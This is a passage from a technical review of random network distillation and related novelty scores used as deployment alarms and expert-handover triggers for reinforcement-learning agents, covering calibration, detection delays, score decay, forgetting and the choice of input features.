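Designers can reduce one of the two mistakes by leaving failures out of the data that counts as familiar. Guérin and colleagues found that monitors improved when they removed the images that the classifier got wrong before fitting the monitor. FIPER and FAIL-Detect similarly fit their scores for robots only to successful runs. If the warehouse robot's designers left out every run in which it hit the shelves, its usual approach to that corner could count as new, and the alarm could sound there. This wouldn't prevent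 the other mistake, because the painted floor would still set off the alarm.

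## The view that a modified bonus can be one part of a safety monitor

A novelty score that misses some dangers may still be useful in a monitor whose other detectors catch them. Selby and Staley (2022) take this view of RND in *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*. They moved it from training to deployment, where it signals when to replace a learned policy with a trusted controller, and describe it as "one component in a suite of tools".

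### From a noisy score to a decision

Selby and Staley train their policy with PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm. An image network turns the last four frames into features, which the policy uses to choose actions. The RND target and predictor take the same features as input, because the monitor should respond to changes that affect the agent's behaviour. The predictor trains on the states PPO collects, but its errors are not used to update the image network.

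The score at each step is the mean of 256 differences between the target's outputs and the predictor's. Burda and colleagues square such differences before averaging them. Without squaring, errors of +0.3 and −0.3 cancel out instead of adding 0.18 to the sum.

Selby and Staley also change the predictor's target from p, an output of the random target network, to sin(βp). A larger β makes the target oscillate faster. As p goes from 0 to 1, the sine completes about half a cycle at β = 3 and more than one and a half at β = 10.

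After training, the agent runs for 250 episodes in the training environment, and the score is averaged over each one. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of these 250 averages describe a normal episode.

Single scores are noisy, so during deployment a Kalman filter estimates the current episode's average. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards each new score, and the steps get smaller as evidence accumulates. In the simplest case the steps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which gives a running average, so scores of 4, 2 and 3 produce estimates of 4, 3 and 3. The last stage converts the estimate into a probability:

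z = |estimate − μ| / σ and d = 2(1 − cdf(z))

where cdf(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose μ is 0.40, σ is 0.05 and the estimate is 0.50. Then z is 2, cdf(z) is 0.977 and d is about 0.046, so about 4.6% of normal episodes would have an average at least this far from 0.40. At a threshold of d = 0.005, the alarm sounds once the estimate rises to about 0.54 or falls to about 0.26. Low values count because unfamiliar states can push an average of unsquared errors either way.

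d has the advantage of meaning the same thing in every environment, whereas the range of raw RND scores varies from one trained copy to another. But this holds only if the episode averages follow a bell curve. Only about one ordinary episode in 200 should fall beyond the 0.005 threshold, so 250 calibration episodes provide little evidence of whether the curve fits there.

The calibration is also based on whole episodes, while the monitor checks d at every step. Early estimates use only a few scores, so they vary more. If single scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 10σ, the average of the first 25 has a standard deviation of 2σ, and normal episodes will often reach z = 2 by then. The monitor is therefore unreliable until it has collected more scores.

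Smoothing also delays warnings late in an episode. Suppose the agent enters unfamiliar territory and every score rises by 30σ. After 10 normal steps, a running average over the whole episode passes 3σ on the second unfamiliar step. After 400 normal steps, it takes 45 unfamiliar steps, far more than the 10 to 20 steps of warning that Haider and colleagues' robot arm needed. FIPER avoids this growing delay by summing its RND scores over a sliding window, so old steps drop out.

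### The Breakout experiment

Selby and Staley tested the monitor on a version of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to clear blocks. The game comes from *Meta Arcade* (Staley, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2021), a configurable set of arcade games. The agent trained for 20 million steps on a black background (grey level 0). Selby and Staley then ran 100 episodes at each of seven grey levels: 0, 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90.

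According to Selby and Staley's poster, plain RND scores showed the change only when the shift was severe. Selby and Staley then tried eight values of β from 1 to 10, and β = 3 separated the levels best.

They show results from individual episodes of the monitor with β = 3. The estimate stayed within three standard deviations of μ in an episode on the black background. In one episode at grey level 15, d reached the 0.005 threshold after about 50 steps. They say the lighter backgrounds clearly registered as out-of-distribution, but that they didn't expect excellent performance at level 15. They don't report the share of episodes that set off the alarm at each level, so the experiment gives no true-positive or false-positive rate.

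The result is weaker still because Selby and Staley chose the β that best separated the same grey levels they later detected. They acknowledge that real deployments will bring changes nobody can predict. A stricter test would choose β on grey backgrounds and then test detection on a different kind of change.

The experiment changed only the background colour. Meta Arcade can also alter the game's dynamics, but Selby and Staley left that for later work because such changes may barely affect the image, which would make them very hard to detect. A new background alters much of every frame from the first step, which suits a monitor that averages over the whole episode. The experiment doesn't test a danger that appears suddenly mid-game.

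### Why a rougher target helps near the training data

Plain RND has trouble with small changes because the target and the predictor each give almost the same output on a dark grey frame as on a black one, so the predictor's error stays small. The sine makes the target's outputs differ more between similar frames, so the predictor can no longer predict one from the other.

A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose p follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 across random targets, and its values at two frames have a correlation of s. For β of 3 or more, the correlation between the two values of sin(βp) is very close to

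c = e^(−β²(1 − s))

A linear prediction from one familiar frame leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the variance at the other frame unexplained. For plain p, c equals s, and this fraction is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process. The table compares an ordinary new frame (s = 0.999) with one whose background has changed (s = 0.99).

| Target | Unexplained share, ordinary new frame | Unexplained share, changed background |
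|---|---|---|
| p | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| sin(3p) | 0.018 | 0.165 |
| sin(30p) | 0.83 | 1.00 |

With the plain target, the two frames differ by only 0.018, a gap that training error can easily hide. At β = 3 the gap is 0.147. The ratio between the two shares hardly changes, so the sine helps by making the gap larger than the training error. At β = 30 the target is so rough that ordinary frames look almost as new as altered ones. The best β depends on the scale of p, so 3 may not suit another network.

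Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyse the same weakness in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*. They trained plain RND on points arranged in a ring and found that it scored the empty middle as low as the ring itself. Their theory, which applies to very wide networks, splits the target into patterns that range from smooth to rapidly varying. A pattern contributes to the error only if the target contains it and the predictor fails to learn it. The target and predictor usually have the same architecture, so a random target consists mostly of patterns that the predictor learns easily, and little error remains.

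Jeong and colleagues replace the target network with cosine waves of random frequency. A width α controls how quickly the target's values at two inputs become unrelated:

correlation = e^(−distance²/(2α²))

A small α gives noisy scores, and a large one blurs the boundary of the familiar region, so α involves the same trade-off as β. Setting α to half the median distance between training inputs worked about as well as the best tuned value on 10 of 17 datasets. On each of the 17, at least one of three fractions of that distance (a half, a third or a fifth) did so. Setting β by a similar rule would avoid tuning it on the changes the monitor is meant to detect.

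The new target raised the average score on 18 offline locomotion datasets from 82.5 with plain RND to 87.8. The novelty score served as an anti-exploration penalty in those tests and as an exploration bonus in others. Jeong and colleagues didn't test it as a deployment alarm.

### Did the agent play worse?

Selby and Staley report no game scores, so we can't tell whether the agent played worse on any of the grey backgrounds. They write in their poster that "we define OOD states as being unsafe", which makes every alarm on a grey background correct by definition. If the agent played as well on dark grey as on black, the alarms on dark grey would be responses to harmless novelty.

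The comparison would have been easy, since Meta Arcade scores every game. In Breakout, the blocks are worth 100 points in total and a missed ball loses the agent 100, so an agent that clears 19 of 20 blocks and then misses the ball finishes on −5. Plotting this score against d at each grey level would show whether the alarm corresponds to a loss of skill.

Other experiments suggest that the loss could be large. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained an agent that scored 302 points on Atari Breakout. When they added a rectangle, a moving square or some lines to the background, its score fell to between 0 and 3. When another network translated the altered frames back into the original style, the same agent scored at least 300 on every version. The agent could still play, but only with images like those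 it had trained on.

The size of the loss also depends on the agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed the colours or rules of 17 Atari games, mostly making the games simpler. Every type of agent did worse overall. However, one type that works with objects instead of pixels lost only about 20%, and another, IMPALA, stayed above expert human level on average.

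*Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control* compares a modified score with success. It replaces RND's two random networks with two identical ones. Training pushes their outputs apart on states the agent has experienced and keeps them together on randomly generated states. If the difference between the outputs is x, the reliability is x/(1 + x), which lies between 0 and 1. Before training, the reliability is 0 everywhere, whereas an RND error can be small in an unfamiliar state by chance.

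The controller in that test pushed a simulated point mass towards a goal, and it reached the goal from every tested starting point where its reliability was above 0.5. A second test used four controllers, each trained from starting points in a different quarter of the plane. At every step, the system used the action of the controller with the highest reliability, and it reached the goal from every tested position. The system did use reliability after training, but the task was simple. The controller also couldn't handle the unfamiliar starting points, so the test included little benign novelty. Random states are easy to generate when they consist of positions and speeds, but random pixels would look nothing like an unfamiliar room.

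### Asking other agents for advice

Other researchers use RND scores during training to decide when a learner needs help. Mistakes matter less there than in deployment, because an unnecessary request only wastes some of the teacher's time and a missed one only slows learning.

*Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019) puts three agents on a 10-by-10 grid with three landmarks to cover. Each agent has its own RND networks. An agent asks for advice if its prediction error is above 10, and another agent answers only if its own error for that state is below 3. The asking agent follows the majority of the answers. Each agent has a fixed budget for asking and another for answering.

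Advice sped up learning only slightly when the three agents had reached different stages of the same training. It helped more when each had trained on a different layout. With a budget of 5,000 requests, the team scored 0.75 out of 1 after 15,000 episodes, compared with 0.66 without advice. After 20,000 episodes, it scored 0.89 with advice and 0.86 without. İlhan and colleagues switched advice off whenever they evaluated the agents, so these figures measure what the agents had learned, not how well the novelty score would protect them in use.

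The same researchers later identified a problem with the method. If no teacher is available early on, a learner can become familiar with a state while still acting badly in it, and then won't ask for help there once a teacher arrives. In *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020) therefore train the predictor only on states where the learner has received advice. The score then measures how new the advice would be, so a familiar state can keep a high score until a teacher has helped with it.

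### RND-DAgger

*Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) uses RND to decide when an expert should take control. Its method, RND-DAgger, builds on DAgger. A learner trained on demonstrations can drift away from the expert's usual path and reach states the demonstrations never covered, so DAgger collects the expert's actions in the states the learner reaches and retrains the policy on them.

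In RND-DAgger, the expert takes over when the RND score passes a threshold, and only the expert's actions are added to the training data. After each round, both the policy and the predictor train on the enlarged dataset. The threshold is a multiple of the mean score on the training data. Biré and colleagues tried multiples from 1 to 4, and 2 worked best on all three of their tasks. This rule is simple but doesn't set a false-alarm rate. With a multiple of 2, at most half of the training states can score at or above the threshold, but the actual share depends on how the scores are spread.

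The expert hands control back only after the score has stayed below the threshold for a minimum number of consecutive steps (the "minimal expert time"). This was 30 steps for a racing game and 5 for the other two tasks, a simulated running robot (HalfCheetah) and a three-dimensional maze. The table compares RND-DAgger with two methods that use actions instead of states. Ensemble-DAgger measures disagreement among several learned policies and between them and the expert, and Lazy-DAgger compares the learner's action with the expert's. The expert was a program, and the figures are averages over eight runs.

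| Method | Racing: success | Racing: handovers | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: handovers | Maze: success | Maze: handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND-DAgger | 94.4% | 368 | 2,490 | 708 | 71.7% | 1,214 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 95.2% | 2,785 | 2,489 | 1,452 | 62.6% | 2,871 |
| Lazy-DAgger | 93.9% | 3,437 | 2,314 | 312 | 57.5% | 1,238 |
| Demonstrations only | 88.3% | none | 2,455 | none | 36.7% | none |

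RND-DAgger had a clear advantage in final performance only in the maze. In the racing game, it performed about as well as the other methods and needed far fewer handovers.

Some of that reduction comes from the minimal expert time rather than the novelty score. Without this minimum, RND-DAgger made 1,985 handovers on HalfCheetah, more than Ensemble-DAgger. When Biré and colleagues added the same minimum to Ensemble-DAgger, its handovers fell to 315, fewer than half as many as the full version of RND-DAgger made, with a similar reward. RND-DAgger still used less expert time, 11,968 steps compared with 13,474. In the maze the difference was much larger, 16,173 steps compared with 48,125, because Ensemble-DAgger needs the expert's action at every step.

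In the racing game, most of RND-DAgger's requests came from two parts of the track where the learner often failed. This suggests that novelty and failure coincided there, but Biré and colleagues don't report how many handovers prevented a failure. In their illustrated example, the score passes the threshold after the car has hit a wall. A handover at that point is useful during training, because the expert can demonstrate how to recover, but it is too late to prevent the collision in a deployed car. They also warn that an immediate takeover may be impossible or dangerous in complex real-time settings.

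### Later methods

More recent methods for deciding when an expert should take over have mostly moved away from RND. Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, estimate the range of states the system could reach, a technique from the formal verification of dynamical systems. Their method doesn't need a threshold tuned separately for each environment. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a learned estimate of the robot's progress on the task to decide when to call the expert. After the last round of training, its policies succeeded more often on three of four robot tasks than those of ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method that combines novelty with an estimate of risk. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) observes that methods for deciding when an expert should take over focus on whether the expert is needed and rarely study the timing of the takeover separately.

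*ANCHOR* (2026) uses RND as a diagnostic tool to study agents that first learn from a fixed dataset and then continue learning from their own experience. Five predictors train on the fixed dataset and then stay frozen. The novelty threshold is the 95th percentile of their average score on up to 10,000 states from that dataset, so about 5% of familiar states exceed it. On a simulated kitchen task, 77% of the states one agent met early in its further training exceeded the threshold. The figure was 44% for another agent, which lost less performance. On a door-opening task, about 95% of states exceeded the threshold for every agent, and the weak initial policy had little performance to lose. *ANCHOR* reports an association on the kitchen task but doesn't claim that novelty caused the losses.

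These methods use their scores at different stages, and only those that act after training are deployment alarms:

| Method | When the score is in use | What the score does |
|---|---|---|
| Selby and Staley | After training | Switches to a trusted controller |
| *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control* | After training | Chooses among trained controllers |
| FIPER, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* | After training | Warns of failure |
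| İlhan and colleagues | During training | Prompts a request for advice |
| Biré and colleagues | During training | Gives control to an expert |
| *ANCHOR* | During further training, with frozen predictors | Records novelty without affecting the agent |

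## Whether a score that shrinks with visits can still pick out new states

An exploration bonus has to shrink as the agent gets to know its surroundings. One objection to reusing it as a deployment alarm is that, by the end of training, it has become too small to flag anything new. Pecháč and colleagues call this loss of signal one of two serious drawbacks of random network distillation (RND).

A score based on exact visit counts can still pick out new states, because visits lower the score only of the states the agent visits. A state it has never entered still has a count of zero. The table shows the 1/√n score with an alarm that sounds when the score is above 0.1.

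| Visits in training | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No finite value | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 25 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.1 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | No |

A novelty score can pick out new states because it shrinks with visits. If it didn't, a state with 10,000 visits would score as high as a state with one, and no threshold could separate them.

A score that decays with visits still causes some false alarms. Suppose a delivery robot used a goods lift 25 times in training without trouble. The lift is safe but rarely visited, so it scores 0.2 and sets off the alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.25 would prevent this false alarm, but the alarm would then ignore every state with 16 or more visits, including any that the robot had not yet learned to handle.

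A neural network can't keep a separate count for each state. Training it on one state also changes its output on others, which must happen if similar camera frames are to count as familiar. The dispute is over how far the drop in novelty score spreads. If it spreads to unvisited states that differ in important ways from visited ones, the alarm will miss them.

Jeong and colleagues set a condition based on distance from the training data. Inputs close to the data must all score below some value, and inputs far from it must all score above a higher value. Any threshold between the two values then separates the two groups. They treat the condition as a diagnostic rather than a guarantee because the right measure of distance depends on the task. Plain RND did not meet the condition on their ring-shaped data.

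### How far the decay spreads

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses an RND-style error as a penalty when choosing the best of several candidate outputs. In its simplest model, which can be solved exactly, the target and predictor are both linear, and the training data vary in some directions but not in others.

Suppose a robot reports its speed and its motor temperature, each as a difference from the usual value. In training the speed varies but the temperature never does. The predictor learns the right response to speed. Its response to temperature stays as it was at the start, because no training example ever corrects it. Averaged over random networks, the score after unlimited training is

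score = 2 × (temperature difference)²

Training lowers the score only along directions in which the training data varied, but it does so for values of any size, including those far outside the training range. The temperature difference did not vary in training, so a difference of 3 scores 18 however long the robot trained. Speed did vary, so even a speed ten times higher than any in training scores zero.

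Nonlinear networks usually generalise less broadly than this. The bound of Ciosek and colleagues implies that training them longer on the same states can't push their expected score below the posterior variance. Overlong training is therefore a smaller danger than the networks treating a new state as similar to old ones.

Pecháč and colleagues tested whether a shrinking novelty score can still pick out new states in Montezuma's Revenge. They collected 2,700 states from their best agent and trained the novelty networks only on the states up to a given point. They then scored past states, states from the next 128 steps, later states and a random batch. The signal from random network distillation (RND) converged towards zero. When they replaced RND's random target with targets that learn to tell states apart, scores for unseen states stayed much higher and peaked strongly when the agent found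 a new room. They attribute the difference to the random target giving similar outputs for frames within one room, although it separates different rooms well.

A shrinking score is a serious problem for a bonus, which must be large enough relative to the task reward to affect the agent's behavior. It matters less for an alarm, whose threshold can be set as low as necessary. If familiar states score 0.0001 and new ones score 0.001, the alarm can still separate them. The test plots the signal over time, which shows that it shrinks, but without detection rates it doesn't show that new states stop scoring higher than familiar ones.

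*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) found a similar collapse when it used RND as a safety cost during training. Given 44 measurements of the agent's own body, the predictor matched the target almost immediately, which left a nearly constant cost with no usable information about danger. However, an agent that keeps training in one environment may meet few new states, and low scores would then be correct. The cost formula may also have hidden some differences, because it subtracts a running mean from the error and sets negative results to zero. A mean that still included the large early errors would hide small later ones.

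The decay can also stay local to the states visited. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent explored a grid, and RND received only the agent's row and column. RND's error at each cell fell as the agent revisited it, so the error worked much like a visit count. Each cell gave RND a distinct input, whereas frames from a single room in Montezuma's Revenge share most of their pixels.

### The dispute in offline learning

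Offline reinforcement learning provides a closer test of an alarm, because a predictor trains on a fixed dataset and then has to score actions outside it. The policy may overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-exploration*, proposed subtracting a novelty score b from the estimated value of such actions. The learner then estimates the return from its current action as

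r + γ(Q(s′,a′) − b(s′,a′))

where r is the reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Q(s′,a′) is the estimated return from taking action a′ in the next state s′. Subtracting b from r alone would have almost no effect, because the rewards in the dataset all belong to recorded actions, which already have low scores. The policy being trained chooses a′, which may be unfamiliar.

RND performed poorly as b, though it was the natural choice. Rezaeifar and colleagues examined why, using recordings of a simulated two-legged walker controlled by a mediocre policy. They compared the scores of recorded actions with those of actions taken from other states, random actions, and recorded actions with added noise. RND gave recorded and random actions similar scores. An autoencoder, which compresses an action and then tries to reconstruct it, separated them much better, and its error rose with the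 amount of noise. The researchers suggested that random networks extract meaningful features from images but not from measurements such as joint angles.

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues repeated the test on the same dataset in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) and got the opposite result. RND separated recorded actions from random and noisy ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 trained value networks did. The one difference they found in the earlier paper's published code was that its predictor had two fewer layers than its target. A predictor that is too small can't match the target even on the training data, so familiar actions keep high scores. Nikulin and colleagues could not be certain that the smaller predictor caused the earlier result, because the earlier paper did not list its final RND settings.

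They suspected that RND worked badly as a penalty because the policy could not find the actions with low scores. To test this, they removed the value estimates and trained the policy mainly to minimise the novelty score. The recorded actions have the lowest scores, so the policy should have learned to imitate them. With most target designs, the scores stayed far too high, and the policy's actions sometimes moved further from the recorded ones.

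A policy network learns by following the slope of the score downhill. In a small two-dimensional example, when the target received the state and action side by side, the slope was noisy and pointed towards the minimum only from nearby. The slope became smooth when the state instead rescaled and shifted the target's internal values as it processed the action, a design called FiLM. With this change, the policy learned to imitate the recorded actions.

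The resulting method, SAC-RND, scored an average of 85.2 on 18 locomotion datasets, compared with 84.4 for a method that needs up to 500 value networks. Later papers list about 82.5 for SAC-RND, averaged over ten runs per dataset instead of four.

An alarm uses only the score, so a noisy slope doesn't affect it. The relevant evidence is therefore Nikulin and colleagues' first result, which favours RND by showing that a frozen predictor can give high scores to actions it never trained on. But the evidence is a visual comparison of scores on one dataset, without a false-alarm rate. The test also paired every substitute action with a recorded state, whereas an alarm has to recognise unfamiliar states. Random joint movements may also be much easier to detect than the small deviations that come before a fall.

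### How large the predictor should be

A larger predictor can fit the familiar data better, but it may also match the target on inputs it wasn't trained on. Burda and colleagues gave their predictor extra layers. Nikulin and colleagues did not, because they found that a predictor larger than the target sometimes overgeneralised to unfamiliar inputs. They saw this on tasks that use measurements rather than images as inputs. With images, Pecháč and colleagues got the best exploration on Montezuma's Revenge from a predictor with more layers than the target.

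| Work | Input | Predictor compared with target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Rezaeifar and colleagues | Body measurements and actions | Two layers fewer | Poor separation |
| Nikulin and colleagues | Body measurements and actions | Same size | Good separation |
| Pecháč and colleagues | Game images | More layers | Best exploration |
| FIPER | Policy features | Two layers more | Used in a failure predictor |

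FIPER, the robot failure predictor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, takes policy features rather than raw images as input. Its predictor network has about 21 million weights between its hidden layers alone and trains on only a few successful runs. Nikulin and colleagues' warning might apply to a network of that size, although policy features differ from joint angles.

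The predictor's size may matter less with a different target. When Jeong and colleagues used cosine waves as the target, changing the predictor's width made the score smoother or rougher but didn't alter the overall separation between familiar and unfamiliar regions. An engineer building an alarm could compare several sizes on held-out familiar runs and on deliberately altered ones. Held-out familiar runs alone would reveal a predictor that is too small but not one that is too large, because a predictor that overgeneralises gives low scores to familiar runs as well as altered ones.

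### Scores that estimate 1/n

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* tries to make the decay of RND's bonus follow the visit count more closely by correcting its "bonus inconsistency" before and after training.

Differences in error between states before training also affect an alarm, because a state unlike any in the data keeps roughly the error it started with. If that error was small, the alarm may miss the state.

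Distributional RND replaces the single target with N fixed random targets. Each time a state comes up in training, the code picks one target at random for the predictor to match. After n visits, the best prediction f is the average of n such picks. It approaches μ, the mean of all N targets at that state, and its expected squared distance from μ is the targets' variance divided by n. The method therefore estimates

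1/n ≈ (f² − μ²)/(B − μ²)

where B is the mean of the targets' squared outputs, so B − μ² is their variance. Coin-flip networks are the special case in which the targets are always +1 and −1.

Suppose there are two targets, with outputs of 1 and 3 at some state. Then μ is 2, B is 5 and the variance is 1. After one visit, f is either 1 or 3, so the estimate is either −3 or 5. These average to the correct value of 1, but neither is close to it. After two visits, f is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the estimates of −3, 0 and 5 average to 1/2, which is again correct. The formula is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off after few visits. The full bonus combines the square root of this estimate with the squared distance between f and μ, and the squared distance is more dependable for rarely visited states.

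The paper used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, to measure how far each method's scores were from the ideal. After training, the divergence from 1/√n averaged 0.048 for distributional RND and 0.095 for RND over 100 random datasets, with a spread of about 0.04 for each. Before training, the divergence from equal scores was 0.007 for distributional RND and 0.038 for RND. For linear networks, the expected initial gap between two states is proportional to 1 + 1/N, where N is the number of targets. Adding targets therefore reduces the gap only up to a point, since this factor falls from 2 with one target to 1.1 with ten and never goes below 1.

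Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, draw the target output from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² instead of picking from a set of networks. Their estimate is

1/n ≈ (f − μ)²/σ²

For outputs of 1 and 3, this formula gives exactly 1 after the first visit, whichever output comes up. After two visits it gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, which again averages to 1/2 but varies much less than the earlier estimate. Fang and colleagues prove that their estimate never has a higher variance than the earlier one when targets follow a bell curve.

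They also tracked the scores of five states as visits increased. RND gave clearly different scores to states with the same number of visits, which would make a single threshold stricter for some states than for others. The new method's scores followed 1/n, where n is the number of visits, more closely than those of distributional RND. On Montezuma's Revenge, the new method averaged 8,239 points, compared with 6,829 for distributional RND and 5,494 for RND.

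These comparisons with 1/n cover only states in the training data, but an alarm must also recognise states with no visits. Both estimates are near zero wherever f is close to μ, which would imply an enormous visit count. Fang and colleagues got their best exploration results with a mean of 1. If the mean is the same for every state, a predictor that has learned to output about 1 on familiar states may well do the same on unfamiliar ones. Coin-flip networks need their frozen random network to correct the same problem. Fang and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation: their theory treats each state's target distribution as independent, but a network gives similar states similar distributions.

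In offline learning, using distributional RND instead of RND as the penalty raised the average score on the 18 locomotion datasets from 82.6 to 86.0. This is some indirect evidence that distributional RND also handles unfamiliar actions better.

It isn't clear that an alarm score should shrink as 1/√n. The robot's goods lift would still score 0.2 after 25 uneventful visits, whereas a score that dropped to nearly zero after five would stop triggering alarms there. But a policy may need many visits to learn what to do, so a state seen only five times may still be dangerous, which favors slower decay. The right rate depends on how fast the policy learns, which neither method measures.

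More recent work on these scores still focuses on exploration. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) also replaces RND's single random target with a distribution of targets, and it regularises the networks so they can keep learning as the novelty signal changes. Both changes were important for reliable exploration in its experiments.

### Forgetting states seen early

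A neural network can lose what it learned from old data while it trains on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In RND, this makes the score of a familiar state rise again. Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, found a clear example in the Atari game Jamesbond, where every episode starts with the same image but that image's RND score kept rising during training.

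The effect also appeared in a 10-by-10 grid where an agent moved at random and could return to its starting cell only when the episode ended. With episodes of 200 steps, the starting cell's score kept falling. When episodes gradually grew longer, the score rose because the predictor trained on more other states between visits to the start. The same thing can happen when an agent gets better at a game and survives longer.

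The forgetting can also begin late in training. Hwang and colleagues recorded an episode of Jamesbond and scored the moments before the agent died, using predictors saved after 20, 60 and 100 million frames. The scores were lower at 60 million frames than at 20 million, but had risen again by 100 million. By then the agent was more often reaching an ocean scene with a different background and new enemies, which may have displaced what the predictor had learned about earlier scenes.

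To test how much forgetting exploration could tolerate, they multiplied exact visit counts by a fixed factor at each training iteration. In a maze of rooms, an agent with perfect counts reached a reward of 0.6 within 10 million steps, but with a factor of 0.999 it earned almost nothing. At that rate, a count of 1,000 falls to 100 after about 2,300 iterations without a visit, and the 1/√n score rises from 0.03 to 0.1. That score is close to the alarm threshold in the opening example, even though the agent has visited the state many times.

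One remedy is to keep old states in the training data. *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019), which concerns unmanned combat aircraft, stores past states with their target outputs and trains the predictor on batches drawn from this memory. Hwang and colleagues instead store predictors. When the score jumps well above its recent average, their method saves the current predictor and starts a new one. It reloads the old one when the agent returns to a similar scene. This complicates using the score as an alarm, because the jump that should sound the alarm also triggers the switch to another predictor.

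### Freezing, updating or refitting

At deployment, an engineer can freeze the predictor from training, keep updating it, or fit a new one.

Freezing the old predictor takes the least work and keeps the threshold meaningful, but the alarm then depends on what the predictor learned and forgot. It can miss dangers that resemble failures the predictor saw in training, and it can raise false alarms in safe places that the agent last visited early in training and the predictor has since forgotten. Forgetting might occasionally help by making early crashes look unfamiliar again, but nobody controls which states the predictor forgets.

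If the predictor keeps learning, the alarm eventually stops sounding in a state the agent keeps visiting. Suppose a robot gets stuck in a dangerous position it has never been in before, and the alarm sounds while the 1/√n score is above 0.1. At ten steps a second, the count reaches 100 after ten seconds and the alarm stops, although the robot is still stuck. If the alarm instead halts the robot after a single step on each encounter, it will not sound from the hundredth encounter onwards.

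Updating the predictor makes more sense while the policy is also learning. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu use their novelty score when training a robot further, to check whether the policy has seen this kind of state before. A falling score then reflects experience that the policy has had a chance to learn from. After deployment with a fixed policy, only the predictor learns, so a falling score no longer means the robot is better prepared.

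Refitting means training a new predictor after the policy is finished, on data chosen for the purpose. The engineer can leave out failed runs, shuffle early and late states together to prevent forgetting, and reserve some runs for setting the threshold, but must first collect those runs. A finished policy also tends to take a narrow set of routes, so a detour it handled well during training may be missing from the new data and trigger a false alarm. Adding successful runs from varied starting points would reduce this problem.

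Most successful uses of RND outside exploration train a new predictor instead of reusing one trained during exploration. FIPER trains its predictor after the policy is finished. Nikulin and colleagues train theirs on the recorded dataset, then freeze the predictor and the statistic that scales the score before policy training begins. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) trains a predictor only on an expert's state transitions, then rewards a new policy for transitions with low errors. RND-DAgger retrains its predictor as new expert data arrive.

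Selby and Staley are the exception, since they kept the predictor that had trained alongside their policy, but they report no detection or false-alarm rates for their Breakout test. The case for reusing the exploration predictor is therefore much weaker than the case for RND in general. A fresh predictor needs its own data and training run, which removes some of the convenience that made the idea attractive.

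## Whether the score responds to features that matter to the task

Every novelty score measures novelty in some representation of the state. A corridor under dimmer lights produces new pixel values, but it is the same place on a robot's map. The representation determines which differences can raise the score, and no threshold or decay rate can restore a difference that it has dropped. (The change-of-coordinates objection to density applies even to representations that drop nothing.)

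### How a density model groups states

A density model treats some states as interchangeable, even if its designer never grouped them. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare, 2018) puts two states in the same implicit group if the model always gives them nearly the same probability, and if one more observation of either would raise its probability by nearly the same amount. Their pseudo-counts are then nearly equal, even if the agent has visited one state a thousand times and the other never. The groups depend only on the model, so they may not match the distinctions that matter for safety.

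A model might count visits to each room and spread the room's probability evenly over its positions. If 90 of an agent's 100 visits were to a room with ten positions, each of those positions has a probability of 0.09, and one more visit to the room raises it to 91/1,010, or about 0.090099. The pseudo-count formula then gives about 827 for every position in the room, including any the agent has never entered.

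The whole room has only 90 visits. Ali Taïga and colleagues prove that this overestimate grows without limit as visits concentrate in one group. They also derive a corrected pseudo-count, which updates the density model twice and gives exactly 90 here. An alarm using either figure would treat an unvisited position at the top of a staircase as thoroughly familiar.

They tested a room-based model of this kind in a grid of nine rooms, where the agent had to reach a goal in the opposite corner. The bonus encouraged the agent to move between rooms but gave it no guidance within them, so the agent needed frequent random actions to find its way. In some settings it failed completely. A deployment alarm can't use random actions to make up for grouping states too coarsely.

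A safer grouping would put states together when each action has similar consequences in them. Ali Taïga and colleagues use such a grouping, based on rewards and transitions, as their main example. It would group a blue floor with a grey one and separate an oily floor from both, because braking works differently on oil. But building it requires already knowing how the robot brakes on oil, and an alarm for unfamiliar situations can't depend on that knowledge.

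### Four kinds of input

Designers usually choose among raw pixels, features from a random network, policy features and features from a model trained on other data. The table gives hypothetical examples for a warehouse robot.

| Input to the novelty score | Harmless change that could raise an alarm | Dangerous change the alarm could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | The lights dim evenly | A thin cable lies across the aisle |
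| Random network features | Striped tape on the walls adds many sharp edges | Condensation on the lens blurs the view |
| Policy features | Boxes arrive in a brighter shade of the colour the policy uses to find them | A person kneels in the aisle, and training never included people |
| Features from a pretrained model | Someone hangs up a poster of a horse | A stack of boxes leans a few degrees more than usual |

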